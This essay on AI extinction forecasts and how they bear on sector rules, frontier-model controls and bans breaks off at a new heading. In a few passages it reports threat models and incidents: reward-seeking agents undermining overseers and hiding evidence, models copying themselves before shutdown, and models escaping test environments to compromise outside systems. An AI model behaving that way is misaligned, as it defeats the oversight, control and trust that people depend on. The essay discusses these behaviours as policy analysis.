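# Forecasts of AI catastrophe and the political case for government regulation

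## What the forecasts say and what kinds of regulation are at stake

A catastrophe forecast is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. For years, AI researchers made such statements mostly to one another. Since 2023, researchers, heads of AI companies and campaigners have made them to the public in open letters, interviews, books and social media posts. Over the same period, governments have started to write rules for AI, some for particular uses such as medicine or hiring and some for the companies that build the most capable models. When people who build AI say it may kill everyone, does that make good regulation more or less likely?

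The political effect of these forecasts may differ from one kind of regulation to another. A warning about extinction could speed up a bill on testing new models but do nothing for a patient whose scan a computer has misread. The effect also depends on what the forecaster said, because a percentage, a date and a resignation letter give listeners different kinds of information.

### The forms a forecast takes

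Many forecasts are probabilities. Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In September 2026, he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Forecast dates are harder to interpret, because they usually refer to a milestone in AI and not to the catastrophe. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, an imagined history of the next few years. They centred it on 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's modal year, the single year he thought most likely for the decisive speed-up in AI, though still less likely than not. His median, the year by which he thought the chance reached one half, was already 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's median for human-level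 AI was 2031.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that newspapers took 2027 for a confident prediction and then compared it with figures of a different kind from a newer model. By January 2026, Kokotajlo had indeed moved his median date for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2028 to the end of 2030. But the Irish Examiner reported this under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, although the new forecast, as the article noted, gave no date for the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project (2026) has since moved its dates slightly earlier again, judging that events were running at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario.

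*AI 2027* is also a scenario, a forecast in the form of a story. In it, AI agents that write software speed up AI research during 2027, and superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most domains) arrives by early 2028. The United States and China race each other and cut corners on safety. The Irish Examiner reported that in one ending, AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. A reader can picture a scenario and dispute it step by step, but can easily lose track of how probable it is. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author described it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that things move at least that quickly. He added that the team kept the year 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change".

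The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence joint statement in which the signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes no probability, date or proposed law. Leaving these out probably made it possible for the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign it together with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, since the signatories might not have agreed on any of the three.

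Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, left in May 2024 and said publicly that the company had put its products ahead of safety. People who resign in protest give something up, which makes their warning more believable, but they do not necessarily disclose anything new. Forlini (2026) made this complaint in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* about Jacob Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares when he left in September 2026 but offered no specific instance of negligence for a regulator to act on.

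### p(doom), inside the laboratories and outside

Researchers use "p(doom)" to mean a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which here means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The estimate is a degree of belief, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate. Two well-informed people can therefore look at the same evidence and give 1% and 50%.

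They may also be answering different questions, though news stories print their figures side by side as if they measured the same thing. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. The magazine New Humanist gives Hinton's as 10% within thirty years if governments do not regulate AI strongly, so it is partly a warning meant to prevent the outcome. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean something well short of extinction. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, which New Humanist also cites, the median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century, assuming that someone builds superintelligence.

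Axios explains that researchers can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. They may mean little more than that the danger is too large to ignore and too poorly understood to measure. Most other people encounter probabilities of disaster for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, where engineers estimate the risk from tests and past failures, regulators decide how much to accept, and one in ten would be unthinkable. Axios compares the forecast to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe.

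The Boeing comparison is fair to Hubinger in one respect, since it concerns the next aircraft rather than the current one. NDTV reported that he also said he thinks the risk from present models is low and that he fears superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. But this qualification does little to calm people, because they can still ask why Boeing is building the next aircraft at all. Newport reacted this way in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which shows that someone can reject the forecast and still see it as a reason to regulate the forecaster. He is a computer scientist who doubts that current types of AI agents can become superintelligent on their own, but he took Hubinger's words as an admission of recklessness and suggested that Congress might step in.

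A high probability does not alarm people by itself, though. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was 15% and the mean 26%. At least half the respondents therefore gave odds above Hubinger's 10% threshold, though over a much longer period, but 68% said they worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all. The pollsters cautioned that respondents may not fully understand what the percentages they gave imply. Perhaps people also react less to the figure than to who gives it, and would be more alarmed by an estimate from the person in charge of safety than by the same guess of their own on a survey form.

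### The main warnings since 2023

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people signed it, according to Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*.
- Early May 2023: Hinton left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, as he wrote in a post that Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduced.
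- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction.
- April and May 2024: Kokotajlo left OpenAI, and Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who together had led its work on controlling superintelligence, followed within weeks, as Fortune (2024) recounted.
- April 2025: Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill every person on Earth.
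- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with the words "the world is in peril", by which he meant a set of connected crises and not AI alone, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*.
- July 2026: More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported.
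- September 2026: Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 100 million views within days.

### Three kinds of government control

Most of these warnings describe a danger without specifying a law to address it. The proposed laws differ in whom they would bind and what they are meant to achieve.

Sector-specific regulation sets rules for AI in a particular use, such as medical devices, credit or hiring. The regulator that already oversees the field usually enforces them. The rules deal mainly with present harms, meaning those that AI is already causing or is about to cause, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss or danger to children.

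Frontier-model controls apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, however people later use them. They include safety testing, licences, audits and duties to report incidents. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for such controls in *Science* in 2024. According to *New Humanist*'s summary, they proposed that fast-acting expert agencies focus the most pressing scrutiny on the few most powerful systems, while low-risk uses and research stayed protected.

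A pause or ban is a legal halt to training more capable AI, or a prohibition on building superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that its proposed six-month pause would cover only the training of models larger than GPT-4, not other AI research or products already on the market. The ban on superintelligence that US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed is not limited to six months. Yudkowsky and Soares also place their hopes in prevention, because they think superintelligence would be lethal by default but nobody has built it yet.

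### A medical scanner under each kind of control

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that reads chest scans. The firm that sells the tool rents a frontier model from an AI company and adapts it to medical images.

The case is invented, but real products are close to it. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared an Aidoc tool that runs on a foundation model and flags urgent findings on CT scans, according to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*. A foundation model is a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, and it need not be a frontier model. By March the agency had also given its "breakthrough device" designation to a chest X-ray reader that uses generative AI (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*).

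Under sector-specific regulation, the FDA examines the tool as a medical device and deals with the firm that sells it. An FDA advisory committee recommended that such firms report error rates, performance in different groups of patients, and how often the software hallucinates (makes up a plausible finding). The committee acknowledged that this may be hard for a firm that doesn't own the underlying model. RAPS reported that the FDA counts limited visibility into such models among the risks. According to MedTech Dive, the agency has proposed, as one remedy, a confidential file to which the model's developer could voluntarily contribute information. The FDA would then depend on a company that is not its applicant.

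FDA review has gaps even within medicine. The usual clearance shows that a device is substantially equivalent to existing products, but does not show that patients do better. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, only 3 of 1,059 cleared AI devices in radiology had registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start. Some decision-support software is not subject to device review at all. Guidance from January 2026 sets out which functions are exempt, and Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, saw room in it for wider use of language models. An FDA reviewer assessing software that reads scans also has no reason to ask whether the same model could help someone outside the hospital design a pathogen or shut down a power grid.

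Under frontier-model controls, the AI company would have to answer that question. An agency, or auditors working under its rules, would test the model for the dangers the forecasters emphasize: help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, deception of its overseers, and resistance to being switched off. If the law requires models to pass before release, a model that fails would never reach the hospital. But a model can pass all these tests and still miss a collapsed lung, or read children's scans less accurately than adults'. And if the device firm had chosen a small, older model, the tool would fall outside these controls even if it read scans badly.

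Under a pause or ban, the hospital keeps its current tool, but the AI company cannot train a more capable successor. This addresses the danger that worries Hubinger most. It does nothing about misread scans or criminals who use the existing model. Patients also miss out on any diagnoses a better model would have made. If only one country adopts the pause, laboratories elsewhere can keep training more capable models.

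The differences are clearest when the AI company replaces its model with a newer one. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* points out that the FDA has asked for comment on this problem, since the model's vendor, not the device firm, may trigger the change. The FDA needs to know whether the tool still reads scans as well as the version it cleared, while a frontier-model regulator needs to know whether the new model is dangerous in anybody's hands. Under a pause, a more capable replacement would not exist.

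A country can have sector-specific rules and frontier-model controls at the same time, and it can also add a pause. If the forecasts make these policies compete, they do so politically, by changing what voters care about, what legislators spend their time on and whom they trust. A forecast of extinction is directly relevant to frontier-model controls and to a pause. It contains no information about how well an AI tool reads medical scans, so it can help or hurt the rules for that tool only indirectly.

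There are three main views of that effect. Bengio and others who issue the warnings think governments will not control the most capable AI without such warnings. He told New Humanist that public awareness is "one of the most important factors" in managing catastrophic risk. Critics concerned with present harms say the warnings draw attention away from people AI is already hurting and serve the companies whose leaders repeat them. Others, including the technology investor Peter Thiel, think fear will drive governments to impose excessive controls that would do more harm than good.

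## The case that public warnings are needed to get the most capable AI regulated

Bengio's remark about public awareness is the end of a longer argument. Few of the people who issue catastrophe forecasts have written the whole of it down, but most of them defend parts of it, and the parts fit together roughly like this:

1. If people lose control of a superintelligence they will not get it back, so a law that follows the first disaster comes too late.
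2. No regulator of a particular field is responsible for preventing this.
3. Companies that compete with one another will not slow down enough on their own.
4. Legislators will not impose controls on a rich industry unless voters demand them.
5. People who believe that AI may kill the public owe it to the public to say so.

The first four steps are factual claims, and evidence could count against any of them. If all four are true, anyone who wants advanced AI controlled has a reason to warn voters soon. This also involves a value judgement, because controls have drawbacks, such as delaying new medicines, and someone has to decide how much of that to accept to reduce a risk nobody can measure. The fifth step is a moral claim that doesn't depend on the other four. Someone could believe that warnings never persuade a legislature and still believe that the people who build AI have a duty to warn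 everyone else.

### Why a law cannot wait for the first disaster

Safety law usually follows accidents. In 1938, the United States began to require evidence that a drug was safe before it could be sold, a year after a medicine mixed with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people. Waiting for deaths before regulating is grim, but it works as long as people survive to pass the law.

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, think superintelligence is an exception to the pattern. They compare it to a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but conditions in flight are different, and nobody can reach it after launch to repair a fault. Researchers can likewise study an AI too weak to escape their control, but the first real test of their methods is the first AI strong enough to escape, and they may not get another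 test after that.

Paul Christiano has described in more detail how people might lose control of AI. He once led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people could make it safe, so his change of mind carries some weight.

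In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he thinks AI research could be fully automated in anywhere from several months to several years. Once AI systems do the research, each improvement produces more and better AI researchers, which make further improvements. He thinks this loop might produce more progress in algorithms within six months than the field has made since 2017, when the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced. Developers train AI agents by rewarding them, and an agent that pursues reward hard enough may get more of it by undermining its overseers and hiding the evidence. If superintelligence arrives before anyone has solved that problem, Christiano expects people to lose control of it permanently, and says that "most people could die".

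Christiano calls the evidence for the feedback loop very uncertain, and others doubt that it will run so fast. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. But they agreed that the difference hardly matters for policy, because governments need a plan at either probability. This step in the argument therefore requires that the loss of control be irreversible and possibly sudden, but not that it be likely.

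The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may mean imposing measures that turn out to be useless, but if governments wait for proof, they may have no defence when the danger arrives.

This step can also be challenged because it suggests that lawmakers will have no smaller accidents to learn from, when by late 2026 they had several. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), models had in some cases escaped poorly secured test environments and compromised outside systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued that such incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risk. If he is right, the ordinary method of learning from accidents may be enough. The forecasters can answer that weak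 systems are already showing the behaviour they fear from strong ones, and that no one will get more warning than this. Both readings fit the incidents so far, but legislators who want to act can now cite real incidents as well as theory.

### Why regulators and companies will not do it unprompted

Like the FDA reviewer in the hospital example, a banking or employment regulator has no reason to ask whether a model could escape its overseers, and no one else in the United States has a standing duty to ask. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, reports that AI companies have no mandatory national framework, only a voluntary one that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. The federal government can still intervene, as it did in June 2026 when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline.

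This step of the argument is weaker in Europe, where the EU's AI Act already places duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. So the forecasters can fairly say only that the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, has nobody whose job is to look for such dangers.

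The companies' own employees have argued that competition prevents restraint. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement they published in July 2026, describes every company and every country as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Scribner calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would be better off if they all slowed down, but each one gains by continuing, whatever the others do.

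That may be the wrong description of companies whose leaders believe the forecasts. A chief executive who expects an uncontrolled race to kill everyone does not gain by continuing after rivals have stopped, and would prefer to stop too if assured that they really had. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the main obstacle in it is mistrust. Public statements can help overcome that mistrust in a way that private conviction cannot. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, explained in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Knowledge is common when everyone has it and knows that everyone else has it. The Center for AI Safety gave the same purpose for its one-sentence statement in 2023.

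Some evidence counts against the claim that companies never slow down alone. Scribner reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had halted some development over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards. Christiano also thinks developers can do a great deal by themselves, including slowing down and sharing evidence about risk. But a company gives up little by halting briefly to fix a known fault. The forecasters want to know what a company would do if the fault took a year to fix and a competitor was three months behind, a choice no company has yet faced in public.

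### Voters and the duty of candour

The claim about legislators has the least evidence behind it, though Hinton's experience offers a little. He addressed a briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026 (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) that he came away slightly more optimistic, but cautioned that senators who choose to attend such a meeting already care about the risk and do not represent Congress as a whole. If private briefings by experts mostly reach senators who are already concerned, someone has to give the others a reason to come, and voters are the obvious candidates.

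But some people in this camp don't act as if voters were essential. The July statement is a request to the US government, and its authority comes from who signed it. A few hundred senior employees may be able to persuade an administration directly, in which case frightening the public is unnecessary for that purpose. The step also depends on warnings making voters want regulation, which only surveys can show.

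Even if public warnings don't lead to regulation, insiders would still have a duty to be candid. A patient is entitled to hear what the surgeon believes about the risks of an operation, even if the patient will go ahead anyway, and the public, unlike a patient, did not agree to the risk. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, claimed that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but express fear in private, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). If the claim is accurate, the public has been hearing a more reassuring estimate than the one insiders rely on. Keeping quiet to avoid panic or protect a share price would then be a kind of deception.

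Experts who warn the public candidly should share their doubts as well as their fears. Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction, but he also said in that interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. Christiano put his own figures in a footnote in September, 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and cautioned that they were not precise or stable. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), ten weeks later, he said the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked more like 10% than 1%. Experts who owe the public an honest opinion should also say when that opinion changes, even though such a quick revision may unsettle listeners.

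The duty requires people to say what they believe, and perhaps to correct those who misreport it, but not to seek the largest audience or use the most frightening wording. Fulfilling it also does not rebut Newport's charge that people who go on building what they fear are reckless.

### What the forecasters ask for

The mildest demands concern testing. In October 2026 Hinton wanted frontier models to go through something like drug approval, with developers gathering evidence of safety and independent evaluators examining it before release. Developers now mostly release a model and watch what happens, so his proposal would shift the burden of proof to them. It would follow the American drug law of 1938, which was passed in response to deaths, but would take effect without waiting for AI to cause them.

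Hinton and Bengio were also among roughly 400 scientists from 34 countries who signed an open letter that Reuters reported that month. The scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious security incidents. Under their proposal, developers would at first isolate such models from outside networks, with independent oversight. Six companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House a month before the letter, but the scientists did not consider these enough.

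A required off switch goes a little further. SB 1047, a California bill co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024. An off switch is useful against a model that misbehaves inside its developer's data centre, but less useful against the system Christiano describes, which might hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere before anyone used the switch.

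*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The July version had 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately described tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the request as a call to slow down now, a stronger demand that many signatories might have refused to sign. The statement does not specify the tools. Presumably they would include some way for rivals to check one another's compliance,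 since without it the mistrust that drives the race would remain.

An international treaty would make such tools mandatory. Hinton thinks states could agree to one despite their quarrels, because no government wants AI to replace humanity. His only doubt is whether they will act in time. Kokotajlo and Erdil concluded in their debate that if the world is going to need a treaty that includes China, the United States should stop antagonizing China.

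The most severe demands are for a pause or a ban, and these vary a good deal. Christiano, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's board, is asking OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. This is partly because a rival could use leaked methods to race ahead if a company later slows down for safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano expects the security repairs to take at least months, possibly six to twelve, and admits that few people share his view.

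The Future of Life Institute has gone from calling for a pause to calling for a prohibition. Its October 2025 statement, which Hinton and Bengio signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Yudkowsky and Soares want an indefinite worldwide halt. Under their plan, governments would put large collections of advanced chips under international monitoring and would be prepared, as a last resort, to destroy a data centre that violated the treaty.

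### Disagreements over policy and tone

Some of these demands differ in kind, not just in strength. A system of approvals is built on the assumption that some applicants will pass. Yudkowsky and Soares think that no superintelligence built with present techniques should pass, and that a model's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave once it can overpower its testers. Christiano is somewhere between them and Hinton. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI systems will help find a solution during the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares think this amounts to asking an untrustworthy system to certify itself.

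Hinton's requests have varied. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that developers should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. In September 2026, a Daily Mail article, which the Russian site ИноСМИ translated as *"Крестный отец ИИ" выступил с пугающим прогнозом* (2026), reported that he urged the government to ban superintelligence. A month later he said that AI will not stop, and should not, given its value to science and medicine. Banning superintelligence and licensing everything below it could reconcile these positions, but a legislator would need to know where to draw the line, and the forecasters have not agreed on that.

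They also disagree about whether to work inside the companies. Christiano joined OpenAI's board because he thinks the company could reduce the risk considerably if it rises to the occasion. In a discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter who also once had ties to the company was "sad and disappointed", and wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave with low integrity. Working inside a company directly affects candour, since insiders know more but have more reasons to choose their words carefully.

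The warnings vary just as widely in tone. Yudkowsky and Soares put universal death in the title of their book, and Soares has urged people who work on AI policy to state their fears plainly, because listeners take their cue from whether the speaker seems embarrassed. The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, does not mention death or extinction. It opens with the "dramatically better future" that AI could help create, then warns of systems beyond human understanding or control. Saying less probably brought in more executives, as with the one-sentence statement of 2023. Each style has a drawback. A legislator could read the July statement without learning that some of its signatories fear for everyone's life, or read no further than the book's title.

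Christiano's warnings can change in tone when others retell them. Mowshowitz (2026) opens *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* by summarizing Christiano's view as a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That figure is conditional and has no one-year limit, unlike the 10% Christiano gave for the next year.

### Sector-specific rules as a complement

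Most people in this camp say they also want sector-specific regulation. When critics complained in 2023 that the one-sentence statement on extinction ignored present harms, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once, and named bias and misinformation among those that need attention. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter raised propaganda and job losses alongside the loss of control, and asked for legal liability for harm caused by AI. Yudkowsky is less accommodating, and has suggested that the only AI he might exempt from a halt is AI trained purely on biology problems. That exemption would not cover a chest-scan reader built on a frontier model.

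The obvious objection is that political time and money are limited. A committee may have room for only one AI bill in a session, and people who can evaluate a language model are scarce and expensive. If that bill is about extinction risk and the new agency hires the experts, rules for software used in hiring will be delayed another year, even if no one intended that.

A decent answer to part of this is that a frontier-model regulator would deal with a handful of very rich companies and could charge them for its work, as the FDA charges drug firms for reviews. It might also help the sector regulators. If it could demand test results and incident reports from developers, it could give the FDA information that device firms can't supply.

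None of that gives the committee time for a second bill. The forecasters' remaining reply is that preventing catastrophe should come first, because a rule on medical scanners can't help patients if everyone is dead. That is hard to fault if the risk is as large and as near as they think. But sector rules complement frontier-model controls only when the calendar has room for both, and Hinton's one or two years to prepare, or Christiano's 10% within one year, leave very little room. Someone who believes those figures ought to put frontier-model controls first and let other AI bills wait. It seems they should also be open about this with the people waiting for those bills.

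## The case that the warnings distract from present harms and serve AI companies

People who are waiting for rules on present harms have objected to the warnings since the first open letter. In March 2023, days after the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused the letter of fearmongering in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Two years earlier, they had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, which they compared to parrots because the models string together likely words without understanding them. The pause letter cited that paper, which annoyed them. In their statement, they wrote that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and spreading synthetic media.

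Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, also objected that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's own supporters, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

Critics often combine the complaint that the warnings distract from present harms with the complaint that they serve AI companies, but either could be true without the other. Someone with no financial stake in AI could still warn a committee about extinction and take up time it would have spent on present harms. And a company could profit from frightening people even if legislators kept working on problems like hiring software as before.

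### Limited attention

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Its simplest form contrasts future risks with current ones. In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter had made much the same point a month earlier in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, saying that a focus on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people AI already affects.

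Critics repeated the complaint after the warnings of September 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) quoted Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team. She said that people were again talking about existential risk while neglecting present dangers, and pointed out that armies already use AI systems to kill. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thought that America's public-interest regulators no longer function and that the press was missing this. If he is right, the warnings' harm to the public goes beyond a delayed bill, because sector-specific regulation depends on those agencies.

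Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, gave the same answer as Hendrycks, calling it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Price and Connelly have both helped to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they are defending their own field. They also argued that the dangers are connected. For example, if algorithms that keep people on their phones contribute to a mental health crisis, society becomes worse at handling every other threat. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also wanted both kinds of danger discussed.

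This is a good answer about individuals, but it doesn't cover a committee with room for only one AI bill. Even when time is scarce, though, the distraction hypothesis holds only if the time spent on extinction would otherwise have gone to present harms, rather than to tax policy or naval procurement. The warnings could also bring more attention to present harms, for example if a senator attends a briefing because Hinton is speaking and then hires an AI adviser who takes up deepfakes.

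Some evidence suggests that the warnings had not crowded out much by the autumn of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, recalled that until then, politicians who discussed AI regulation at all talked about data centres, jobs, education, mental health, discrimination and civil liberties. By then they had heard three and a half years of warnings. This is one journalist's impression, and nobody knows what the same politicians would have done without the warnings. Researchers can use survey experiments to test whether the warnings distract members of the public, but they can't randomly assign legislatures to hear them.

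### A change in what "AI risk" means

Warnings might also do harm without taking up more of officials' time, by changing what officials mean by "AI risk." An agency with a fixed budget for AI safety could spend all of it testing whether models help people make pathogens, leaving nothing for present harms, and still truthfully report that it had done its job.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, says that this change of meaning has already happened. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. He writes that tobacco companies defended themselves from the 1950s onwards by casting doubt on the evidence of harm and asking for more research. He argues that AI companies have found a better strategy by talking about much larger harms that haven't happened. He notes that American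 documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 listed proven risks and did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. Within seconds she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up, and she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

His history is slightly oversimplified. The White House's 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* did discuss superintelligence, but concluded that it should have little influence on current policy. That conclusion supports his view that official priorities have changed since. But von der Leyen's speech doesn't show that the extinction warning led her to weaken the Act. Companies and governments had many commercial reasons to want lighter rules, and would have pressed her for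 them even without the warning.

His colleagues Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that officials who compare extinction with present harms tend to put extinction first because they multiply probabilities by numbers of people. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it saves 8,000 lives on average. If a trillion people might live later, it saves another million, and by this measure no rule about hiring software can match it. Loi and colleagues object that the probability is only a personal judgement, and that the method looks neutral but leaves out whatever it cannot count, such as dignity or a right not to suffer discrimination.

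This argument is against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. It is weaker against forecasters who fear for people now living. At Hubinger's 10%, the expected death toll is 800 million people alive today, without counting future generations. The objection about dignity and rights still applies to them.

Loi and colleagues are more convincing when they say that the two concerns stop being complementary once somebody ranks them this way, because one is then "designed to override the other". AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously too, but it objects to using them to settle every question of priority in advance.

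### Who counts as an expert

A legislature that wants to know whether a model can escape its overseers will ask people who build models, and most of them work for a few companies. Someone whom a computer program rejected for a job has no expertise to offer on that question. The *Nature* editorial, part of which the AI Now Institute reproduced, complained that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves others out. Amba Kak directs the institute, a New York research group that studies AI's social consequences. She told the journal that the industry's open letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

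Gebru and colleagues wanted different people to have a say, including migrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, artists whose work companies had copied, and workers traumatized by filtering models' outputs. They distrusted academic AI researchers almost as much as executives, because Silicon Valley funds so much academic AI research. They also thought that describing software as a powerful mind shifts the blame for what it does from the company to the machine. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, it matters a good deal in court whether the chatbot "went rogue" or its maker sold a faulty product.

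Loi and colleagues give one example of privileged access. In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy is a foundation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. People worried about existential risk therefore had access to a senator, but Loi and colleagues don't say what the adviser recommended, or which proposal on discrimination or labour suffered as a result.

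The problem seems easier to fix than limited time. The right people to ask are model builders for questions about models escaping human control, and job applicants rejected by an algorithm for questions about hiring. It arises when one panel answers both kinds of question, or when officials assume that knowing how a model works means knowing how it affects a tenant or a patient.

### Shared pictures of the future

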